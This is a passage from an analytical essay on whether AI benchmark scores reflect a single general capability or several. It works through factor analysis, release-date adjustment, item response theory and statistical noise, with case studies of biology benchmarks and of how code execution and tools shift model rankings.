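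Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variance on average. They acknowledge that one number can't fully capture capability and say they chose it for simplicity. The errors varied by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things.

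### Why release dates matter

Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age. Benchmark scores could correlate for a similar reason, since newer models are better at almost everything.

Suppose a model's recall score is t + a and its coding score is t + b. The trend t depends only on when the developer released the model and has a variance of 9. The other parts, a and b, are independent of the trend and of each other, and each has a variance of 1. Each score then has a variance of 10, and the two have a covariance of 9, so across generations they correlate at

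9 / √(10 × 10) = 0.9

Within one generation, t is the same for every model and only a and b vary, so the correlation between recall and coding scores is 0. A laboratory choosing between models released in the same month could not use recall scores to predict which one codes better, even though the correlation in the historical data is 0.9.

Epoch AI's correlations may be partly of this kind. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and Epoch AI points out that models that far apart would rank similarly on almost any test. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for how many parameters (adjustable numbers) a model has. If so, the factor largely reflects a design choice that developers already know.

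To test whether a common trend in release dates explains the general factor, Krakauer estimated the trend in each of five benchmarks across 19 models, subtracted it, and correlated what remained. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations stayed positive, so the trend explains some of the general factor in this sample but not most of it.

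Krakauer also divided models by period. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four released from September 2024 onward. He suggests that the general factor is weakening as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. But four models are far too few to show this, and he accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor.

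His strongest evidence for specialisation is the correlations that remained after he removed the first component from the five benchmarks. MATH (mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (science) still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K (school arithmetic) and HumanEval (short programs) at 0.53. The average over all pairs was −0.24. Because the first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, each model's remainders had to add up to about zero, which forces an average correlation of about −0.25. The negative average is therefore not evidence that models trade one skill for another. The two positive correlations are harder to explain this way, though they come from only 19 models.

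A lower correlation within a generation doesn't necessarily mean that abilities are separate, either. Suppose t is a single ability with a variance of 9 across generations but only 1 among models released together. With a and b as before, the correlation falls from 0.9 to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Models of the same age differ less in ability, so noise makes up more of the difference between their scores. We should therefore expect a moderate drop even if there is only one ability, though a correlation near zero would be evidence against a single ability.

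### One factor, but better predictions from three

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, combined date adjustment with a test of prediction. Zhu used data as of 6 July 2026 from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model in the same harness. The data cover 96 configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu calls four of the benchmarks economic because they imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools, and asked whether these four measure something that the other eight do not.

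The structural test for a separate economic factor used parallel analysis, which retained only one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the random-data threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57.

Zhu then adjusted for release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark:

zⱼ = β₀ⱼ + β₁ⱼd + rⱼ

Here zⱼ is a configuration's standardised score on benchmark j, d is its release date, and rⱼ is how far the score lies above or below the line. Zhu repeated the factor analysis on the rⱼ values, and parallel analysis again kept one factor.

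To measure how much the general factor had weakened, Zhu extracted three factors and calculated the first one's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common. The 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found is a share of all the variance, so the two figures aren't comparable. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after Zhu adjusted for release date. The drop of 14.9 points was just under the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance, and the 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. With one row per model instead of one per configuration, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points. Release date therefore seems to account for part of the general factor, but these data don't show how much.

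Although parallel analysis supported only one factor, the three that Zhu extracted after date adjustment are fairly easy to interpret:

- Agentic work, including the professional tasks and work at a computer terminal.
- Academic knowledge and following instructions, including GPQA Diamond.
- Hard reasoning, mainly a physics benchmark.

All four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the first factor. A hard terminal-coding benchmark and a test of broad knowledge that Zhu had not classed as economic did too, so "economic ability" would be a poor name for that factor. The third factor correlated with the other two at 0.67 and 0.72, not far from the 0.75 in set 2, where parallel analysis would miss a real second factor.

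The predictive test can pick up weaker patterns. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and split the configurations into five groups. Using four of the groups, Zhu estimated three factors from the other eleven benchmarks and fitted a model to predict the hidden benchmark from those factors. Zhu then predicted the fifth group's scores on the hidden benchmark, and repeated the process until every group's scores had been predicted. For comparison, Zhu made the same predictions from a simple average of the eleven benchmarks.

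For the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the hidden scores have a variance of 1. These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that limits the size of the weights. Another linear method gave nearly the same improvement, but two methods based on decision trees did worse with three factors than with the average, by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods also predicted worse overall, and Zhu trusts the linear ones more. With only 96 rows, flexible methods can easily fit noise, so the reversal may reflect the small sample more than the number of abilities.

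The three factors also improved linear predictions of the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. This suggests that models differ in more than one way across the whole set, so the improvement isn't evidence of a special economic ability. Zhu did not run the harder test of hiding all four economic benchmarks at once, so some of the improvement may come from one of them helping to predict another.

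The results of the two tests are compatible, because parallel analysis checks whether a second factor is large, while the predictive test checks whether more factors improve prediction at all. Statistically, one number is a good approximation and several are slightly better. Whether the improvement matters in practice depends largely on whether a decision is sensitive to the difference between 77% and 81%. A buyer who wants a rough idea of how a model will do on an unfamiliar benchmark can use the average with little loss of accuracy.

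### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI's "deep" and "contingent" worlds are two accounts of the trend t in the example. In the deep world, t is a single ability that rises with each generation, while in the contingent world it is developers' growing investment in many separate abilities. Date adjustment can't distinguish between the two because it removes the trend in either case. As Zhu points out, the adjustment removes real progress as well as any effect of the calendar.

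Some past AI systems were narrow and others were general. AlphaGo was better than any human at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Epoch AI treats "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic focused on coding agents, and its models did well at that without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. The errors Ho and colleagues found for Claude and Gemini models fit this explanation. But most of the models Epoch AI lists at either end of this component date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and developers' priorities may have changed since.

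Epoch AI thinks developers' spending may be stronger evidence. Developers invest heavily in training data and practice environments for particular industries, which would be strange if improving one ability improved everything. Even this isn't decisive, because training on one industry's tasks might also improve performance in others.

Burnell and colleagues came close to training one skill and retesting the others, since some of their models had gone through instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions and answer questions) and others had not. Tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50), which couldn't happen if both factors measured a single ability. However, the study compared existing models rather than running an experiment, and predicting ordinary text is the skill one would most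 expect such training to disturb. The result doesn't show that two useful skills, such as protocol repair and data analysis, would separate in the same way.

In the deep world, scores on an unusual benchmark that was not in the training data should follow the general factor, but they need not in the contingent one. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests that are unusual for language models. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average score on standard benchmarks, which favours the deep world. But one part, a set of visual pattern-completion puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result is too uncertain to count as a counterexample until more models are tested.

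Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, well-known "unusual" benchmarks would give too much support to the contingent world, and researchers would have to choose the tasks for a fair test before anyone knew the scores.

In the deep world, a model that leads on mathematics and coding should also be good at biology, even if its developer has done no special work on biology. In the contingent world, it will be good at the parts of biology that its developer has worked on. Epoch AI found higher correlations within categories, so biology benchmarks might correlate with each other more than a mixed set does. But biology includes both exam questions and long analyses by agents, which Zhu's first two factors separate, so an index built only from biology benchmarks could still combine two or more abilities.

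## What biology benchmarks show when models are compared across them

SecureBio, which tests AI models for biosecurity risks, already publishes an index built only from biology benchmarks, and RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, has analysed biology benchmarks with item response theory. The simplest form of item response theory assumes one dimension. If that is right, a model that scores higher than another on one biology benchmark should score higher on all of them, apart from chance. Anyone can check this against published scores.

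### The one-dimensional item response model

The usual version gives the chance P that a model answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how steeply the curve rises. If a = 1, the chance of success is 50% for a model whose ability equals the difficulty, 73% for a model one unit above it and 88% for a model two units above it. If a = 2, one unit is enough for 88%. For multiple-choice questions, analysts often add a minimum chance of success to allow for guessing.

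Nobody observes a, b or θ. The analyst looks for the values that make the actual pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. This works because the equation can be rearranged as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

The left side is the log-odds of success. When two models answer the same question, their log-odds differ by a(θ₁ − θ₂), and the difficulty cancels out. Easy and hard questions can therefore both measure the same difference in ability.

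A low value of *a* means that the question barely separates strong models from weak ones. *Simulating LLM Evaluation Datasets Using Psychometric Models* (2025) suggests that such a question may be ambiguously worded or may test several unrelated skills at once. A question that requires both virology and working code may therefore look bad in a one-dimensional analysis, and an analyst who deletes bad questions would also delete the evidence for a second ability.

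### Joining benchmarks into one index

Epoch AI's capability index uses the same curve, with a model's score on a whole benchmark in place of its chance on one question. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose there are two benchmarks, both with a discrimination of 1, and we set the difficulty of the older one at 0:

- Model X scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 0.
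- Model Y scores 73% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 1.
- Model Y scores 27% on the new benchmark, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 2.
- Model Z scores 50% on the new benchmark, so its capability is 2.

Z was never tested on the old benchmark, but we can predict that it would score 88%. In the same way, X should score 12% on the new one.

However, Z's number depends entirely on Y. If Y would have scored 50% on the new benchmark had its harness not run out of time, the benchmark's difficulty and Z's capability should both be 1, the same as Y's capability. Y's timeout has therefore raised Z's estimated capability by one unit. The same thing would happen if the new benchmark required code and Y was worse at coding than its recall scores suggest. In a real index, many models link each pair of benchmarks, so one odd model has little effect. But if most of the linking models have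 the same weakness, adding more of them doesn't help.

### The Bio Capabilities Index and RAND's analysis

SecureBio publishes its Bio Capabilities Index on a public dashboard of its test results. SecureBio says the dashboard covers more than three years, nine companies and over a dozen measures, including ABC-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory work with viruses. The index uses Epoch AI's method to combine scores. SecureBio runs its evaluations in identical configurations, which removes one common reason for model rankings to differ between benchmarks.

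Scores are rising, and SecureBio reports that the leading models have passed its human-expert baselines. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai showed scores rising on every biology evaluation on an earlier version of the dashboard. Scores would rise together in both Epoch AI's "deep" and "contingent" worlds.

RAND's analysis, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, August 2026), examined what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. It combined item response theory with a scheme for interpreting the tasks. Many tasks were uninformative, but a set of them still separated models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, are relevant to real-world risks.

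SecureBio's index inherits the one-dimensional assumption of Epoch AI's formula. SecureBio's announcement doesn't report a test of this assumption, and neither does RAND's summary of its findings. RAND's use of item response theory doesn't settle the matter, because some versions of it allow several abilities. With two, for example, the log-odds of success become

a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

where each ability has its own discrimination and d reflects the difficulty. The analyst can then check whether the second ability makes the observed answers much more likely.

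*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted models of this family to the answers of 192 language models on 5,255 items from eight AI safety benchmarks, and found three abilities. A similar analysis of biology benchmarks would need each model's answers to individual questions, not just total scores.

BenchMIRT, a method from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, fits several abilities at once. One of the benchmarks it was used to analyse, WMDP, tests dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP scores were more closely related to general reasoning than to safety, but models with stronger reasoning scored lower because WMDP was scored as a safety test, in which models score higher for failing to provide the knowledge. Anyone who adds such a benchmark to a capability index has to reverse its scores first, or more knowledgeable models will appear less capable.

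### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Item response theory shows how much information this loses. If n questions are all alike, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is about

1 / √(n a² P(1 − P))

With 100 questions and a = 1, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.20 for a model that gets 50% of them right, 0.46 for one that gets 95% right, and 1.0 for one that gets 99% right. The benchmark therefore measures ability five times less precisely at 99% than at 50%. An extra unit of ability raises a model's score from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%.

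*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a finding that nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks show signs of saturation. The *LifeSciBench* paper describes BixBench, a set of computational biology scenarios, as mostly saturated.

Saturation can hide a second ability. If two models both score 99% on a recall benchmark, neither can lead the other there by a meaningful amount, however much their recall differs. Saturation can also change what an index measures. If an index's recall benchmarks are saturated and its agent benchmarks are not, it compares older models on both recall and agent work, but the newest ones almost entirely on agent work. A rise in the index from one year to the next may therefore reflect a different ability from the one it tracked before, even though the units haven't changed.

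Models with perfect scores can still differ in how they reach their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested whether these differences predict performance on harder questions. The researchers took questions that the three strongest older models had all solved, kept only the transcripts of correct answers, and had a language model compare them in pairs. They then used the comparisons to predict the newer models' abilities on the remaining questions. The squared error was 5.3 times lower than when they assumed every new model had the older models' average ability. But when they repeated the test on earlier periods, the method failed to beat that average in four of the ten tests in mathematics and general science. It also underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. An evaluator could use transcripts to look for differences between biology models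 with perfect scores, but shouldn't yet rely on them to rank the models.

The usual remedy is to write harder questions, but a question that no model can answer may be flawed. For *BioEVAL*, a bioengineering benchmark, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) asked experts to review the 20 multiple-choice questions that the fewest models had answered correctly, mixed with 20 that every model had answered correctly, without telling them which were which. The experts wanted to revise or remove 16 of the hard questions but only 5 of the easy ones. Some of the hard questions had vague phrases such as "least important", and others had more than one defensible answer. This is less of a concern for RAND's difficult tasks, because models have recently improved on them, which would be unlikely if most of the answer keys were wrong.

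### When a change of leader is noise

Even if AI capability in biology is a single ability, a stronger model's lead can vary a lot between benchmarks. The lead will be small on a benchmark that is saturated or that separates strong and weak models poorly, so a new model that improves by 10 points on one benchmark and 1 point on another doesn't contradict the single-ability assumption. The assumption is contradicted if two models rank in opposite orders on two benchmarks, but only if chance is an unlikely explanation.

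When a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 0.6 on 100 tasks, this is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049

or 4.9 points. If two models have scores near 0.6 and their errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is 6.9 points. A two-point gap shows nothing. It would take about 4,800 tasks for a gap that small to be twice its standard error.

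Models usually take the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise. The gap depends only on tasks that exactly one of the two models solves. Suppose 30 of the 100 tasks are like this. A two-point gap then means one model won 16 of them and the other 14, which is about as surprising as 16 heads in 30 coin tosses. The standard error falls to 5.5 points, so we would still want a gap of about 11 points before taking it seriously.

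Running each task several times reduces the effect of random variation between attempts, but the score still depends on which tasks were chosen. A model could do consistently well on the benchmark's 100 tasks and worse on another 100 written by the same experts.

We should also expect some changes of leader across many benchmarks, even if there is only one ability. If two equally good models are tested on seven benchmarks, the chance that one of them wins all seven is only 1 in 64.

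### Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

One of the more detailed comparisons is *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?* by LatchBio, a company that sells software to biologists. It compares Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on these six kinds of task, among others. Single-cell analysis studies cells one at a time, and spatial analysis also considers where they are in a tissue.

| Kind of task | Model ahead | Lead (points) |
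|---|---|---|
| Finding and interpreting genetic variants | Opus 5 | 7.6 |
| Genomic surveillance | Opus 5 | 7.3 |
| Preclinical pharmacology of small molecules | Opus 5 | 7.0 |
| Long single-cell analysis | Opus 5 | 3.2 |
| Short single-cell analysis | Sol | 2.0 |
| Long spatial analysis | Sol | 13.9 |

The gap between Opus 5 (60.1%) and Sol (62.1%) on short single-cell analysis is noise. LatchBio counts 574 runs for Opus 5, and the standard error of the gap would be 2.9 points even if every run had been a separate task and Sol had just as many. The lead of 3.2 points on long single-cell analysis is also too small to count for much. LatchBio's accuracy figures for single-cell work therefore don't fit its conclusion that Sol beats Opus 5 on long tasks.

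The spatial result is therefore the main remaining evidence for a reversal. Sol scored 38.9%, Opus 5 scored 25.0%, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 11.1%. The smallest number of attempts per model that could produce all three percentages is 36, with 14, 9 and 4 successes. With 36 attempts per model, the standard error of the gap between Sol and Opus 5 would be about 11 points, so Sol's 13.9-point lead could easily be due to chance. With 100 attempts on separate tasks, the same lead would be just over twice its standard error. Whether Opus 5's three leads of about 7 points could be due to chance also depends on the number of tasks, although chance is less likely to explain three leads in the same direction than one.

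Even if the reversal is real, it could have a cause other than spatial biology. One possible cause is how Opus 5 handles background jobs, which it often starts and then waits for. In all three of its runs that hit the six-hour limit, it was waiting for a job and never received a response. This could explain at most part of the gap, because when LatchBio recalculated the spatial score without the runs that produced no answer, Opus 5 rose only to 27.8%, still about 11 points behind. Some of the gap could also come from the software around the models, since LatchBio ran Opus 5 in two harnesses and doesn't specify which one it used for Sol.

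There is another possible reversal between the two Claude models. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 on six of seven benchmarks, mostly by 8 to 16 points, but scored 4.2 points lower on epigenomics, the study of chemical marks that affect how genes work. One modest loss in seven comparisons could easily be due to chance. LatchBio's results suggest that Opus 5 and Sol are close in ability and may differ on spatial analysis, but the evidence would be much stronger if each score had a standard error.

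### Virology and rare knowledge

Model rankings also reverse between two SecureBio tests that consist only of questions and answers, so code can't explain the reversal. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested. It scored 53.2% on World Class Bio, which has 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of experts have. Three older OpenAI models scored higher on that test: GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%), GPT-5.4 (57.2%) and GPT-5.2 (56.2%).

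SecureBio ran each test at least ten times and reports margins of 1.0 point for GPT-5.4 and 0.6 for GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio. If those are standard errors, the 4.0-point gap between the models is more than three times its standard error, so another ten runs on the same questions would probably rank them in the same order. A different set of 96 questions might change the order, because the choice of questions alone could give each score a standard error of up to 5 points.

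The older models also refused to answer about 16% of the questions, and SecureBio left those questions out of their scores. If GPT-5.4 had answered them and got only about a third right, its lead over GPT-5.5 would disappear. So there is good evidence that these models swap ranks on these particular questions, but weaker evidence that practical virology and rare biological knowledge are separate abilities.

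### Subfields in BioEVAL

BioEVAL can be used to compare subfields as well as kinds of task. Its 22 research groups wrote 380 multiple-choice questions, of which 359 remained after expert review, and chose 218 papers for a test of literature synthesis. In that test, the model reads a paper without its abstract and writes one, and a program measures how close in meaning it is to the original. BioEVAL also has ten questions about images.

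Ye and colleagues ran 21 models on the multiple-choice questions and found large differences between subfields. Many models came close to a perfect score on immunoengineering and diagnostics but scored below 70% on biomaterials or on genetics and synthetic biology. Almost every model also did worse on questions about experiments than on questions about concepts.

These are mostly differences in difficulty, so they don't count against a single dimension. Changes in how models rank from one subfield to another would be evidence against it, but some of those changes will happen by chance in subfields with few questions. Ye and colleagues did not calculate uncertainties or test whether differences between models were significant.

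How well models do in a subfield can also depend on the task format. Models did relatively poorly on multiple-choice questions about genetics and synthetic biology, but relatively well at writing abstracts in that area. This makes it unlikely that they simply lack knowledge of genetics. The multiple-choice questions in that area may have been harder, since different groups wrote the questions for different subfields.

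The leading models changed between formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on multiple-choice questions with 90%, while two smaller, cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were strongest on abstracts. Their lead was small, with similarity scores from 0.63 to 0.72 across subfields, compared with about 0.61 to 0.70 for a group that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. The measure is also rough. Two abstracts from different papers on the same research question score 0.43 on average, so much of a high score comes from being on the right topic. A small lead may reflect a style closer to that of published abstracts rather than a better understanding of the paper.

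Ye and colleagues also found three groups of models that tended to get the same questions right and wrong. Separate abilities could produce such groups, but so could a single ability, because models of similar strength will mostly fail the same hard questions and so resemble each other more than they resemble much weaker models. A better test would first estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then look for agreement between models beyond what those estimates predict.

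### LifeSciBench and a model specialised in biology

LifeSciBench comes closer to showing what happens when a developer works specifically on biology. 173 scientists wrote its 750 tasks, and graders score each answer against about 25 criteria on average. A model passes a task if its answer earns at least 70% of the points. OpenAI tested five models, including GPT-Rosalind, its own model for the life sciences.

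| Model | Mean score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. For n models it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The two columns rank the models in the same order, so every d is 0 and ρ = 1. All five models answered the same tasks in a single turn, although each received files through its own interface. The result shows that partial credit doesn't affect the ranking. But both columns come from the same answers, so it isn't evidence that the ranking would carry over to other tasks.

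The formula also shows that such figures are unstable with five models. If GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro swapped places in one column, ρ would fall to 0.9. That swap could easily happen by chance, because the 2.1-point gap between their pass rates is smaller than its standard error, even with 750 tasks. If GPT-Rosalind fell from first to last and the other four kept their order, ρ would fall to 0. A low correlation among a few models may therefore come from a single problem with one of them.

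The best model varied from task to task. GPT-Rosalind had the highest score on 386 tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the sole leader on 214. GPT-5.5 therefore led at most 150 tasks on which GPT-Rosalind did not also lead, even though its average score was higher than Gemini's. OpenAI interprets these counts as evidence that the models have complementary strengths. However, five identical models would each lead about 150 tasks by chance. GPT-5.5 may also have fewer wins because GPT-Rosalind, from the same developer, does well on the same tasks and scores slightly higher. More useful evidence is that Gemini's wins were more common on some of the difficult tasks that require exact outputs, such as a DNA sequence.

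GPT-Rosalind's advantage over GPT-5.5 was also uneven. On tasks with no attached files or links, GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% and GPT-5.5 passed 29.9%. On tasks with files or links, they passed 28.1% and 21.9%. If we treat each group of tasks as one benchmark and assume both have the same discrimination, a one-dimensional model predicts the same gap in log-odds for each group, so GPT-Rosalind should have passed about 35% of the tasks with files or links. The shortfall is only about 1.4 standard errors, and a lower discrimination for those tasks would also explain it within the one-dimensional model.

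The differences between types of criterion are harder to explain by saturation or poor discrimination, either of which would keep gains near zero. GPT-Rosalind scored higher than GPT-5.5 by 0.086 on explaining mechanisms, 0.079 on designing experiments and 0.078 on criticism and validation, but by only 0.001 on criteria that required the model to generate or construct something exact. The closely related criteria for sequences and structures do separate models and are far from their ceiling, with success ranging from 18.0% for Grok 4.3 to 46.9% for GPT-Rosalind.

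This suggests that producing exact biological outputs depends partly on something other than the scientific judgement that improved in GPT-Rosalind. GPT-Rosalind was still the best of the five on sequences and structures. GPT-Rosalind and GPT-5.5 may differ in more than their biology training, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI also made both models and wrote the benchmark. Still, a laboratory that needs exact DNA constructs might gain almost nothing by switching from GPT-5.5 to GPT-Rosalind, even though GPT-Rosalind's average score is 0.057 higher.

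## How code execution and tools change scores and rankings

Any two benchmarks differ in several ways, so when a model leads on one and trails on the other, evaluators can't tell from the scores which difference is responsible. They can test one difference at a time with a matched pair, which is two versions of a task that have the same scientific content but differ in one condition, such as whether the model has to run code.

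### Matched pairs in DISSECT

*Same Biology, Different Scores* introduces DISSECT, a benchmark of nine biosecurity tasks for agents. Two matched pairs of tasks cover molecular biology and reasoning about biosecurity, and in each pair, one version requires code and the other doesn't. As far as DISSECT's developers know, no earlier benchmark for biology agents separated tasks this way.

Of several leading models tested, some scored close to the maximum without code and close to zero when they had to run it, and rankings could reverse between the two versions. Code tools sometimes made results worse on tasks that mainly require reasoning, and some refusals occurred only when a tool interface was present. The abstract describes the evidence as preliminary and gives no scores for individual models, so it doesn't show whether chance could explain a particular reversal.

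If a reversal in even one matched pair persists over enough runs, it shows that a single number can't reproduce those models' scores on both versions. But two pairs are too few to show how common reversals are, or how much requiring code lowers scores in biology generally. If the two pairs gave different results, the cause could be the subject or some quirk of either task.

The version that requires code probably also takes more steps, and long tasks are hard for agents anyway. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), which gives agents 1,780 tools from four natural sciences, GPT-5's success rate fell from 60.6% to 30.9% as tasks became longer. Some of the collapse in DISSECT could therefore come from length rather than from the need to program.

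### The tool-use effect and ranking reversals

The tool-use effect is how much a model's score changes when the only difference is the tools or whether the model must run code. The example below shows two invented models on one matched pair. Each score is the share of runs that succeed.

| Model | Without code | With code | Tool-use effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

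The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

−0.10 − (−0.60) = 0.50

The interaction also equals the sum of A's lead without code (0.10) and B's lead with code (0.40). The ranking reverses only if the interaction is larger than A's lead without code. If B had scored 0.25 with code, the interaction would have been 0.05, and A would still have been ahead.

With ten runs in each of the four cells, the standard error of the interaction is

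√((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 10) = 0.26

The interaction is just under two standard errors from zero, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Forty runs per cell would halve the standard error to 0.13.

Showing that code reverses the ranking of A and B takes more runs than showing that it hurts A more than B (the interaction). Without code, A leads by 0.10, but the standard error is 0.16 with ten runs per cell, so A may not be the better model. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 100 runs per cell.

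More runs of one task also don't show that the result holds for other tasks. Suppose the true interaction varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.4. If an evaluator has two matched pairs and runs each version ten times per model, the standard error of the average interaction is

√((0.4² + 0.67/10) / 2) = 0.34

where 0.67 is the sum of the four products above. Even with unlimited runs, it would be 0.28. With 20 matched pairs and one run of each version, which is the same amount of work, it falls to about 0.20. And nobody could estimate the 0.4 with any confidence from two pairs in the first place.

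When code changes two models' scores by different amounts without reversing their ranking, the difference is weaker evidence of a second ability, because a single ability can produce it when scores are near the maximum. Suppose two models score 99% and 90% without code, and the version with code is three units harder on the scale of the one-dimensional item response model. Their scores then fall to 83% and 31%, drops of 16 and 59 points, although both results follow from one ability. Some models' scores on DISSECT without code were close to the maximum, so a large difference between two models' drops could arise this way, but a reversal of their ranking could not.

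### Allowing a tool, requiring it and changing the harness

Researchers describe several different experiments as testing the effect of tools:

- Allowing a tool: the agent can use it but doesn't have to.
- Requiring a tool: the agent can't finish the task without it.
- Changing the harness: the model stays the same, but the software around it changes.

An agent may ignore a tool that it is free to use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a software task on which an agent took 41 turns without calling the tool under test. The paper concludes that a task like this can't measure the tool's effect, and that evaluators should record how often the agent used the tool as well as whether it was switched on. Otherwise, a result of "no effect" could mean either that the tool is useless or that the agent never tried it.

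Requiring a model to use tools adds work, which can lower its score. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) tested models on writing code that describes electronic circuits. In the setting with tools, a model couldn't submit its answer as text and had to find the relevant files with Linux commands and edit the right one. Most models did worse this way than when they simply wrote the answer, and in several cases they also did somewhat worse than in the agent setting without tools. They may have struggled to format and order their commands, or made mistakes when saving the answer to a file. Either problem could also explain why code tools hurt on some of DISSECT's reasoning tasks, where code helps little and can still go wrong.

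How much code execution helps depends on the task. *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday product tasks, added code execution for 11 models. The gains were largest in filtering by several conditions, collecting complete data, and adding up results. They were smaller when the agent had to choose the right threshold or work out how one step depended on another. Analysing biological data requires both kinds of skill, although *E-Bench* doesn't include biology tasks.

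Changing an agent's tools may have little effect on its score. An agent that already has one good way to do something may gain little from a second. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) compared coding agents that could act only by running code with agents that had other sets of tools. Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points in every setting it tested, though the cost and the steps the agents took changed.

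Researchers often change several of these things at once. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) used language models to annotate published experiments on coding agents. It found 298 comparisons in which more than one thing changed, such as both the harness and the model. In 111 of them, the researchers credited their system as a whole without separating the causes. A biology benchmark that compares one company's agent with another's has the same problem.

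### LABBench2 with and without tools

LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, has more than 1,900 tasks. Laurent and colleagues ran leading models on it both without tools and with the tools available to each model, mainly web search and code execution. Because the models could choose whether to use the tools, the comparison measures the effect of having access to them.

| Family | Main demand | Result with tools |
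|---|---|---|
| LitQA3, PatentQA, TrialQA | Finding and reading one paper, patent or clinical trial | Large gains |
| SuppQA2 | Finding and reading the extra files of a paper | A clear gain, but scores well below those for a paper's main text |
| FigQA2, with no paper supplied | Finding a paper and interpreting one of its figures | Still a bottleneck, although models find papers more reliably |
| DbQA2 | Extracting exact information from specialist databases | Still among the hardest families |
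| SeqQA2 | Handling DNA and protein sequences exactly | Large gains, with models closer together |
| CloningQA | Designing a complete procedure for joining and copying DNA | Large gains, with models closer together |

Laurent and colleagues call tools a "great equalizer" on the sequence and cloning tasks, and think code execution is probably responsible. DISSECT appears to show the opposite, since requiring code there produced a gap between models that had all done well. The likely reason is that the tasks demand such different things without code. On sequence tasks, a model without code has to get every letter right itself. In DISSECT, some models could already do the task without code, so requiring it gave them a new way to fail. Whether tools raise or lower scores, and whether they narrow or widen the gaps between models, depends on what the task would require without them.

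Within the sequence family, tools especially helped with subtasks that involve calculation, such as finding the share of G and C letters in a sequence or the speed of an enzyme reaction. A model's average score on SeqQA2 therefore depends partly on how many of the 20 subtasks involve calculation.

LABBench2 comes closest to a matched comparison when it presents the same sequence task with the sequence in the question, in an attached file, or in a database from which the model must retrieve it. Models generally did slightly better with the sequence in the question than in a file, and very badly when they had to retrieve it. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 appeared to do better on cloning tasks with files, provided they had tools. There are only 14 cloning tasks, though, so each one is worth about 7 percentage points.

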